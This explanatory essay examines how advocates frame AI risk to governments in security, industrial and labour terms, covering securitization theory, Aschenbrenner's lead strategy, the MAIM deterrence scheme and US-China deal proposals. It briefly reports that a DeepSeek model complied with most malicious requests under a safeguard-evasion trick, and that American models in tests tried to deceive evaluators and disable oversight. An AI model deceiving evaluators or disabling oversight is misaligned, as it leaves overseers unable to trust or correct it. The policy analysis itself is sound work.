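# Framing AI risk in national-security, industrial and labour terms: what it has won from governments and what it has cost

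## What it means to frame AI risk as a matter of security, industry or jobs

Over the past decade a loose group of researchers, campaigners and company executives has tried to get governments to act on the chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Some argue directly that human survival is at stake. Others talk about rivalry with China, industrial strength and employment, which are terms ministries already work with. Both are framing the issue, which means presenting it so that one aspect defines the problem and suggests the remedy.

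### Risks and frames

Four risks recur in the debate. Misuse is harm that people do with AI, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend and that nobody can correct. The worry about job loss is that it will be too fast or too lasting for workers to adapt to. Concentration of power means that a government, company or faction uses AI to get around the checks that used to hold it back. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discusses all four in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

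In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) writes that a speaker frames a situation by selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, to promote a certain definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American news, in which the omissions mattered as much as the content. It treated a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgment, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

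Wording alone can strongly affect which option people choose. Entman cites an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The cautious option was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as saving 200 for certain, but by 22 percent when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths.

Amodei has framed one worry about AI in several ways. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an earlier essay in which he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He then imagines the report a competent national security official would write about it. In the same essay, he expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The table roughly sketches four versions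 of that imaginary country and who in Washington would take up each.

| Version | The problem | Who would act | Typical remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential | People lose control of their future to systems they cannot correct | The president and the State Department, with other governments | International limits on building such systems |
| Security | A rival state or a terrorist group gets these abilities first, or steals them | The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the Commerce Department's export-control office | Export controls, protection of models against theft, pre-release testing |
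| Industrial | The country neither owns nor hosts the machines and depends on whoever does | The Commerce and Energy departments | Subsidies, power supply, government purchasing |
| Labour | Employers replace staff faster than people find other work | The Labor Department and the Treasury | Wage insurance, tax breaks for keeping staff, income support |

(Export controls here are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to certain countries. Pre-release testing is the examination of a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. The remedies in the industrial row are what economists call industrial policy.)

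All four rows concern the same AI systems, but the remedies barely overlap. Wage insurance does not make an uncontrollable system controllable. An export control may delay a rival's system but does nothing about the one at home. A subsidy for data centres could make the problem arrive sooner.

Job loss is hard to classify because it is both a risk of AI and a way to frame other risks. A union that talks about layoffs because it fears them is stating its concern. If an advocate mainly fears extinction but talks about layoffs because senators listen to that, the advocate is using jobs to frame a different risk. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which is happening, and many people sincerely worry about both job loss and extinction.

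### Securitization and macrosecuritization

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of security framing in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, and *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, breaks the process into its parts. A speaker tells an audience that something threatens the survival of a thing the audience values, such as the state or its citizens, and asks for exceptional measures "outside the normal bounds of political procedure". The speaker has securitized the issue if the audience accepts both the threat and the measures; otherwise the attempt is only a "securitizing move". Political leaders are the obvious speakers, but the 1998 book also lists lobbyists and pressure groups, so the theory can apply to AI advocates.

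This idea draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that some sentences do things instead of describing them, like "I do" at a wedding. Wæver argues that the word "security" works the same way, because an official who uses it claims a special right to act, whether or not the danger is real. In September 2014 Barack Obama called the Ebola epidemic a potential threat to global security, said he had told his team two months earlier to make it a national security priority, and announced a military command centre in Liberia. Ebola was a real danger, and Baele and Thomson still treat this as a clear case of securitization.

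The theory's founders mostly disliked the process they had described, because emergency talk leaves less room for political argument. Later scholars are split over it. Baele and Thomson report Stefan Elbe's work on HIV/AIDS, which found that treating the disease as a security matter could raise awareness and release money, but that it also favoured national responses over international cooperation and moved the work from civil society towards military and intelligence organisations.

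Much of what US officials say about AI and security doesn't meet the 1998 definition. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded 25 texts from US government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and found two ways of speaking. Speakers using threat language name an adversary and call for urgent, exceptional action. Those using risk language point to diffuse future harms and call for precaution through ordinary regulation. The study's sharpest contrast is between a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The commission's report mentioned China 696 times. Passages about militarization made up 10.67 percent of its coded material and 1.60 percent of the order's, while passages about regulation made up 3.34 percent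 and 20.32 percent.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that agencies' mandates shape how they talk, which is plausible, though two documents can't establish a general pattern. They also point out that the order's main requirement for developers, to report on the training and testing of very large models, resembles what drug makers and airlines already face. That requirement didn't need securitization, but a regime in which the state registers, monitors and controls every AI system above a certain capability probably would.

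Most securitization aims to protect one nation. Macrosecuritization works on a larger scale, and in the AI debate it aims to protect humanity. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, framed AI this way in 2023 in a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leopold Aschenbrenner also expects enormously powerful AI in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the essay as national securitization because it sets out to protect the "free world", led by the United States, against rivals such as China. China is a necessary partner under the first framing and a large part of the danger under the second.

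It is also harder to persuade people of a threat to humanity than of a threat to their country. Buzan and Wæver, who introduced the concept in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), start from the observation that states easily cast each other as threats, while it is hard to find an audience for claims made on behalf of the whole world. The political scientist Nathan Sears blames this pull towards national security for the failure of past attempts to macrosecuritize global dangers. Measures taken purely for national security can still benefit other countries, as when a government requires AI developers to stop their systems from helping with biological weapons.

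### One Chinese word for safety and security

English speakers can signal a frame by choosing "safety" or "security". The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) makes the usual distinction that safety concerns harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary. The article responded to Britain's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security.

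Translators therefore have to choose between "safety" and "security", and the choice is contestable. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services, uses "security" in its own English title. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology mostly uses "safety" in its translation, reasoning that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) concludes that the same rules put political security first. It notes that violations of "core socialist values", including the undermining of national unity, top the standard's list of 31 risks, and that developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It cautions Western researchers who see Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety converging.

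The document supports both readings. It also requires companies to audit their code for vulnerabilities, look for hidden backdoors in models and obtain consent before they train on personal data. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to settle what the word means by measuring which words appear near it. They scored how strongly pairs of words are associated within a span of 15 words in official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that the words always appear together. The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in EU texts (0.52) and "robustness" in American texts (0.38). In Chinese texts, the word most strongly associated with *anquan* was "stability" (0.24).

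Guo and Zhang infer from this that *anquan* is in practice a synonym for keeping social order. Their numbers are less decisive, since "evaluation" and "rights" follow at about 0.23 each. It seems safer to say that the word covers public order, technical testing and the protection of users. A Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* may have any of these in mind, or loss of control, and a foreign listener can't tell which from the word alone.

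### Who does the framing

Safety nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety depend on donors, chiefly a few large foundations. The best known is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. AI companies also lobby for themselves, and not always for the same policies. Anthropic, for instance, backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety practices. Companies can also benefit from the race argument, the claim that the United States and China are in a contest for AI that one of them will win. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviewed 62 academic publications and found critics who suspect that this argument serves technology firms and defence contractors by weakening the case for regulation. Think tanks turn these concerns into memos and draft rules, and legislators in Congress and the states decide which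 of them become bills. In China the party-state has most of the power, and a company must file its model with the Cyberspace Administration before a public launch. Expert advisers work close to the party-state. Carnegie Endowment (2025) names Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, as leading figures behind the China AI Safety and Development Association. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes several of the laboratories that do safety research, including the Shanghai AI Lab, as government-backed.

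### Four tests, and the trouble with cause

People who disagree about whether a framing "worked" are often checking different things. It helps to ask four questions separately.

1. Did it win attention? Speeches, hearings and headlines count here and nowhere else.
2. Did a measure follow, such as a law, an order, a budget or a binding rule?
3. Did the measure address the risk that the advocates meant? Someone who fears loss of control and obtains a ban on chip sales has a measure, and still has to show what it does about loss of control.
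4. Did it last? Biden's 2023 order put reporting duties on the developers of the largest models, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

A framing can do well on the first two and badly on the others. Amodei makes a similar point about his own side. Safety advocates, including Anthropic, have so far concentrated on transparency laws, chip export controls and data about AI's effects on work. He says "these are not enough", though they felt like all that was possible.

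Even a framing that passes all four tests may have had no effect. Kahneman and Tversky could change the wording and hold everything else constant, but nobody can do that with a government. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, pose serious risks to cybersecurity. Amodei credits such evidence for the new openness he sees among policymakers. But he was also presenting AI as a matter of national strategic consequence, and his company was publishing a legislative proposal on model testing, backed by a promise of substantial money. The event, the lobbying and the framing all came within months of each other.

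Officials can also choose a frame to justify a measure they already want. If agencies speak as their mandates dictate, a document's language may reflect which agency wrote it more than who persuaded that agency. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced the audience. Research on securitization has done little to solve this problem. Baele and Thomson complain that its empirical studies are rarely clear about their methods and almost never explain how they chose the speeches they analyse.

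Evidence that a framing produced a government measure is stronger if the framing came first, if officials gave it as their reason when they had nothing to gain, or if a similar event under a different framing led to a different result. The content of the measure matters most. Chip controls aimed at China are hard to explain without an argument about China, but a testing requirement is weak evidence for any one framing if the existential, security and public-safety arguments would all have led to it.

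## The case for speaking to governments in the language of national security

Most people who bring AI risk to governments as a national security matter believe that it is one, but they disagree about what governments should do. Some want the United States to stay ahead of China and use its lead to be careful. Others want each power to be able to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. A third group wants the two presidents to make a deal. These plans rest on shared beliefs about how states behave and what kind of danger AI is.

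### Why take the matter to the security agencies

Governments can ignore a danger for years and then act within weeks. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI to provoke the same kind of response as Covid. He recalls that almost nobody took Covid seriously in late February 2020, but a few weeks later the United States had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP.

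His other precedent, the atomic bomb, fits less well. Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to the president was already about a weapon, but the government at first just set up a committee and gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000. It didn't begin a full-scale project until December 1941, about two years later. By Aschenbrenner's own account, officials acted after most of the scientists had come to believe that a bomb was possible, which suggests that evidence influences governments more than security language does.

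Security agencies also have powers that other departments lack. Aschenbrenner argues that no private company can keep its work from a foreign intelligence service that makes stealing it a top priority. That level of protection requires extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, work inside sealed government facilities and physical defence of the data centres. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow in a year when the situation changed every week and someone had to decide, from ambiguous test results, whether to delay a training run by three months. He also does not want chief executives to hold what he regards as military power. He writes that the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", whereas courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained armies for centuries.

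Another argument is that the risks really are security risks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI systems together as threats to national security. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts. The paper describes several ways control might be lost, including people gradually handing over decisions until they can't take them back, or someone deliberately releasing a dangerous system.

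They worry most about AI research done entirely by AI. They imagine one system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. They think anyone who ran this process at full speed would probably lose control of it. Safety researchers have given much the same warning for years, and it appears here, without being softened, in a document written for defence planners.

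Another, plainer motive is political. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025), observes that Republicans have little appetite for regulating a commercial technology but might be more willing to make a strategic one reliable. He suspects that some people who predict the security state will step in mainly mean that "this is going to be a really big deal". Even critics of the frame agree that it helps people get a hearing in Washington. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

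Leicht doubted that the government would go along. When Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian uses. The companies were already paying for their own research, and a takeover would have cost a great deal and angered the technology investors in Trump's coalition. Like the critics of the race argument, Leicht suspected that companies gain from national-security talk, since established AI developers can use government ties to keep newcomers out. He wrote a year before Claude Mythos Preview, so his evidence about the mood in Washington is old. His point about the companies' interests still holds, though their argument could be correct even if they benefit from it.

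### Stay ahead, and spend the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that safety depends on an American lead. He begins with military power. In the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual work, would do the work of an enormous staff of weapons scientists, and he thinks it could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then give as large an advantage as decades did in 1991. Such a lead might even defeat a nuclear deterrent, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch.

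In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of position a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that advocates of racing seldom use the term.

Aschenbrenner next argues that China can compete. In 2024 it could already make chips good enough for AI, at a higher cost. In the previous decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal what it had not invented, because American companies guarded their research so badly.

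He thinks a treaty would not solve the problem, at least early on. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built more would have gained little. If a few months of AI progress can settle the contest, a country could win it by cheating. Both sides know this, and each expects the other to be tempted.

So he relies on the lead itself for safety. If the lead were only two months, he expects the United States would keep racing without a pause for fear of China. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months at a critical point, or move a large share of its computing power from building stronger systems to making them controllable. He calls this "cashing in" the lead. Once China saw that it would lose, Washington would offer it a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. In return, China would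 accept safety rules and give up its own attempt at superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner presents much of this as a forecast. He writes that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies will merge more or less voluntarily into a government-led project, and that Congress will pay trillions for chips and power. Close allies would join under an arrangement like the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear work. For now, he asks for an immediate effort to secure the AI companies against spies, and for data centres on American soil.

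Amodei's version is more about tyranny than loss of control. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he calls it an "entente strategy", after a forthcoming paper from the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits with any country that supported it. More and more countries would join, until the remaining rivals were better off giving up the contest. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies are permanently dominant, and describes the plan as his current guess.

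He was no more confident in an interview with ChinaTalk. He accepted that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, but said Americans must somehow also protect themselves from the systems they build. He acknowledged that his way of keeping China from jumping ahead while protecting Americans "may be futile".

In *2028* (2026), Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and thinks stricter policy could extend this lead to between 12 and 24 months. It argues that in a close race, companies on both sides would release models without prudent checks and governments would delay rules for fear of falling behind.

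It also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When the US government's AI testing body used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead.

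The company asks Washington for three things: tighter chip export controls, action against Chinese firms that train their models on output harvested from American ones, and promotion of American AI abroad. All three would build or protect a lead, but none includes a plan for using it. Amodei's June 2026 essay partly addresses this by combining the coalition of democracies with mandatory testing at home. Outside examiners would test the most powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block a release. That would delay a dangerous product but not necessarily the training of the next model, which is where Aschenbrenner wanted to use the time a lead provides.

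A national lead also does not give any one company room to slow down. Even if the best Chinese model is 18 months behind, OpenAI still has Google and Anthropic a few weeks behind it. This is one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a single government project. The entente keeps the companies separate, so its safety argument works only if a domestic rule binds all of them.

A long American lead during which nobody slowed down would count most directly against the case for staying ahead. Evidence that China isn't racing would also count against it. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. Aschenbrenner answers that the Communist Party will "wake up" once it sees what AI can do. This makes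 China's present behaviour weak evidence either way, but the answer can't hold indefinitely if China doesn't start racing.

Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have so far done worse than his technical ones. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), Dubach finds his essay more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that the government has loosened export controls where Aschenbrenner expected a security response. The date he set for a government project has not yet passed. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the entente strategy on national-security grounds. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he calls it "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests", whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

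### Deter any bid for dominance

In a footnote, Aschenbrenner concedes that a country about to fall permanently behind would have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues build their strategy on that incentive. They reject a voluntary halt to development, because armed forces want exactly the capabilities that would trigger the halt and nobody could verify that the other side had stopped. They also reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, had proposed. They argue that satellites would easily spot the site, that a large fraction of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals, and that Beijing would not wait to learn whether the project had worked.

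Their own proposal starts from the position of a country watching a rival rush to build superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dictate terms to everyone else. The watching country therefore has reason to stop the project whichever outcome it expects.

A state also has the means to disrupt an AI developer's work. Spies could read the developer's internal messages through an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Saboteurs could corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, and because training runs are unpredictable, the developer might blame bad luck. If that failed, the state could openly attack cooling systems and power plants, and eventually fire missiles. The developer could bury its data centre, but construction would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions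 of dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

A government that understands all this expects that it would lose any project it started, so it doesn't start one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers in the Cold War. They believe the great powers are already in this situation and that it doesn't require a treaty.

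*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes several measures to keep deterrence between AI rivals stable. Governments should develop better cyberattacks against AI projects, so that nobody has to use missiles, and tell rivals clearly in what order they would escalate. Data centres should be far from cities. States should agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear attack. They should also allow inspections, so that a rival does not bomb a site that only runs chatbots. Alongside deterrence, the paper proposes tracking every advanced chip, partly through software that reports its location, to keep such chips from terrorists and small hostile states. It also calls for more domestic chip manufacturing.

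MAIM appeals to people who fear loss of control because it can work even if governments don't share that fear. China might sabotage an American project purely to avoid American domination, and the project would still stop. This matters because Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to make officials reckless. They think leaders racing for superintelligence might accept a chance of disaster above ten percent. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere.

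The scheme assumes that rivals can detect a dangerous project in time. Training a system meant for dominance may look much like training a commercial one, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could one day examine a site and report only whether it complied. But they also warn that automated research could produce ten years of progress in one, which would leave a rival very little time to notice, interpret the evidence and act.

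It also assumes that sabotage works. An attack has to delay the developer for longer than it takes to restore a saved copy, and the attacker has to be able to repeat it. The other side must see the attack as a limited act rather than the start of a war. The most capable AI must also continue to need a few huge, visible sites, because if developers learn to do the same work with far less computing power, there will be no obvious target.

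MAIM is hard to refute because good covert sabotage looks like an accident. The clearest evidence against it would be a country openly taking a large lead while its rivals did nothing. Anthropic is recommending something close to that test. It expects a US lead of up to two years to discourage aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing, while Hendrycks and colleagues write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". Both groups use the same security language with the same officials, but they predict opposite responses from China.

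### Offer a strong president a deal

Some safety advocates use the security frame to argue for an agreement with China, and pitch it to Donald Trump in particular. In *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), distributed by RealClearWire, independent AI safety researcher Jason Hausenloy praises Trump's record as a negotiator, mentions his hopes for a Nobel Peace Prize, and calls preventing a race to superintelligence the biggest deal still open to him.

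Hausenloy distinguishes between two races, one for ordinary AI products and one for superintelligence, an idea borrowed from congressional testimony by Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy. On this view, the United States should compete hard on products, in everything from drug discovery to drone warfare, and make sure nobody finishes the race for superintelligence. This lets a politician support a ban on the most dangerous systems and still sound tough on China.

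Hausenloy argues that his deal could be enforced because large data centres use so much power that other countries can find them, and chips could carry location trackers. If China cheated, Trump could threaten cyberattacks on the offending sites. This would use the threat of sabotage, as in MAIM, to enforce a treaty. The proposal also responds to Aschenbrenner, who thinks cheating would be too easy. But the deal would fail for the reason Aschenbrenner gives if a country could train a superintelligence in secret or on modest hardware.

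Hausenloy also promises a carrot but doesn't say what Washington would offer. Instead, he lists evidence that Beijing might already be willing to cooperate, such as warnings from Chinese academics and a call for cooperation from the Chinese ambassador.

Beall, who now heads the AI Policy Network, made his own appeal in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, written for the conservative site Townhall as Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. He describes himself as a sceptic of broad cooperation and says he had just returned from talks with Communist Party advisers and heads of Chinese AI laboratories. The Chinese participants complained about export controls and asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk. Beall took the complaints as proof that Trump's policy was working. He argues that the Biden administration's talks with China in Geneva two years earlier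 produced nothing because Washington had no leverage then.

Beall proposes what he calls a competition floor. Above it, America competes without restraint and tightens export controls further. Below it, the two governments coordinate on two dangers that threaten them both, the use of AI as a weapon and "runaway" AI, meaning loss of control. He tells Townhall's readers plainly that in controlled tests American models have tried to deceive their evaluators and disable oversight.

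Beall's request is small. He wants one sentence in a joint statement acknowledging shared risk, and an official on each side with the authority to build a way of coordinating. Hausenloy, by contrast, wants a ban on superintelligence. A president could grant Beall's request in an afternoon without slowing any project. The value of this would depend entirely on what the two officials did next.

Beall's use of leverage is also a little puzzling. Export controls are supposed to bring China into talks, yet he wants them tightened whatever China does there. Pressure usually wins concessions because the other side hopes to see it eased. He might answer that China needs no such incentive, since a runaway system in either country threatens both. In that case China would be negotiating because of the shared danger, and the controls would matter less than he says. His argument would be weaker if talks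 stalled because Beijing wanted relief from the controls first, or if a one-sentence joint statement led to no working channel between the governments.

### What officials picture when they hear "national security"

Advocates also argue, mostly on internet forums, about what to say in meetings with officials. One who talks to American policymakers holds that they see little difference between AI that causes a national security crisis and AI that kills everyone, because either is a very big deal. Many safety advocates care a great deal whether a catastrophe kills 99 percent of people or all of them, because civilisation could restart if some survived. In this person's experience, most officials don't. An advocate can therefore talk about a national security crisis, or about AI overthrowing the US government, without making the risk sound less urgent.

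But an official has to picture a particular crisis, and "national security" brings to mind China or a war rather than an American company losing control of its own system. The same advocate concedes this, and adds that "kills everyone" doesn't convey the idea either. Whichever phrase advocates choose, they still have to explain how a system could come to pursue aims nobody gave it and why its makers might be unable to stop it. The advocate recommends, without much confidence, opening with the security emergency and then giving that explanation.

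Others support the security frame because they see no better option. In the summer of 2024, as Trump's return to office began to look likely, one participant worried that JD Vance regarded AI safety as a left-wing cause, and hoped that national security officials might have enough influence with Republicans to rescue it. The same person said that outreach to these officials would almost inevitably lead to a government crash programme to build advanced AI, but favoured the outreach anyway. An opponent replied that national security framing had a poor record with earlier global dangers and that Republicans care about other things too.

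An official's mistaken view of AI risk matters more for some measures than for others. An official who thinks only of Chinese spies will still vote to protect a company's models from theft, which also helps against terrorists. One who thinks only of terrorists may well support pre-release testing. But if the proposal is that an American developer stop a training run because its engineers no longer trust the results, an official who has learned to think of AI danger as a Chinese lead will see it as a proposal to let China win.

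## The case that national-security framing makes the danger worse

An official who sees a pause at an American company as helping China has misunderstood safety advocates. Critics of the security frame doubt that better briefings would help. They argue that governments made the same mistake about earlier dangers, that talk of a race between rivals can start one, and that advocates lose influence once security agencies take charge of a technology. Some of these claims have better evidence than others.

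### How governments handled earlier threats to humanity

Shortly before his death in March 2023, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears finished a doctoral dissertation on why states so often fail to act against dangers that could end civilisation. The abstract, reprinted in the memorial notice *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, contrasts framing a danger as a threat to humanity (macrosecuritization) with framing it as a threat to national security. Sears argues that when the national framing prevails, the great powers fear each other more than they fear the danger, and joint action fails.

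He looked at ten attempts to persuade states that all of humanity was at risk. They were about the control, spread and prohibition of nuclear weapons, nuclear winter, biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming, the later "climate emergency", the loss of biodiversity, and AI. He studied three in depth: the effort from 1942 to 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

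Atomic energy fits his argument best. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused to stop building a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Many of the scientists who wanted international control had already lost their influence because the work had moved into the military.

The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to classify. Governments agreed to ban a whole class of weapons, and the ban is still in force, but the treaty provides for no routine inspections and the Soviet Union signed it while running a large secret weapons programme. Sears's abstract lists it among three cases of "macrosecuritization (failure)", and the brackets seem to allow for cases that were not outright failures. The AI case was still unfinished when Sears completed his thesis, before the Center for AI Safety's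 2023 statement on extinction and before most governments had any policy on advanced AI.

All three cases Sears studied in depth involve technologies with military uses. Rival governments would probably have competed over these technologies however anyone described them, and competing officials naturally talk about national security. So the framing may be a result of rivalry as much as a cause of it. Sears's theory allows for this. He thinks three conditions decide which framing prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the strength of interested groups at home, and leaders' beliefs about the threat. Campaigners can hope to influence the last two, but not the balance of power.

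The successes don't settle the matter either. A critic who applied Sears's work to AI in 2024 lists the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons and nuclear non-proliferation as cases where humanity framing worked at least partly. But no army needed the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their bombs while others promised not to build any, so those five could support it for purely national reasons. By contrast, *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) argues that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded, and that researchers have struggled to explain why. If so, governments rarely accept humanity framing, but we can't conclude from the record that they would have accepted it if nobody had mentioned national security.

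Humanity framing may not be safe either. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023), a response to an earlier article by Sears, asks in its subtitle whether existential security means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". A global emergency could justify exceptional powers over the whole world.

### Sears turned against Aschenbrenner

The 2024 critique of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* began with a word count. Aschenbrenner writes "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. He uses "existential" seven times, three times about the race with China and only once unambiguously about AI as a danger to humanity. The critic concludes that he repeats the framing Sears found most harmful, and that this framing would rule out a moratorium or a single international project before anyone had properly considered them.

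The critique is strongest on Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead over China and then use it for safety. He needs officials to believe that national survival depends on AI so that they will build the lead, but the same officials would have to relax before they used it for safety. The critic doubts that they would. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed, and in the late 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that didn't exist.

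The critic is more hopeful about a treaty than the Baruch Plan's failure would suggest. In 1946 one side already had the bomb, but nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to hand over a weapon. Governments would also save the enormous cost of building superintelligence. There might also be enough time, since drafting and negotiating the Baruch Plan took only about a year.

Readers who replied to the critique found weaknesses in it. Sears counts an attempt at macrosecuritization as a failure only if states don't reduce the danger enough, so the critic had written that national framing was "definitionally" dangerous. One reader answered that nobody can prove a fact about the world with a definition, and the critic accepted that the wording was poor. The critic also called the definition slippery, because states might deal with a danger effectively without agreeing that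 humanity was at stake. Many people who take AI risk to security agencies are hoping for that outcome.

Another reader pointed to a disagreement about how long it would take to make superintelligence controllable, which has little to do with framing. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers could do it with perhaps six months of extra work at the right moment. Even a modest lead would be very valuable if he is right, but a two-year lead would help little if the problem takes decades. A third reader agreed that Aschenbrenner had ignored the alternatives but still thought his plan was more likely to be right. Several readers asked why humanity framing should succeed for AI when it had usually failed before. The critic's main answer was that AI companies have said publicly that their products could threaten humanity, whereas oil companies never spoke as plainly about the climate.

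### How talk of a race can start one

In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of a real race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. In a race, developers have a reason to cut corners on safety, and conflict becomes more likely. The language can bring on some of this before any race exists, because people can act on the belief that they are in a race even when they are wrong.

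Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh took the argument further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this conclusion and agrees that China is not visibly racing, though others dispute this. It warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

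Some of the storytelling was certainly careless. A Transformer article by one of ÓhÉigeartaigh's co-authors repeats a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded it was just a sales pitch.

An example with invented numbers shows how a belief about a rival can change what a sensible government does. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. The table gives the value of each outcome to A. B faces the same choice with the same values.

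| What the countries do | The loser can catch up | The winner takes all | The winner takes all, and winning is better than peace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A races, B holds back | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| A holds back, B races | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 3 | 2 | 3 |

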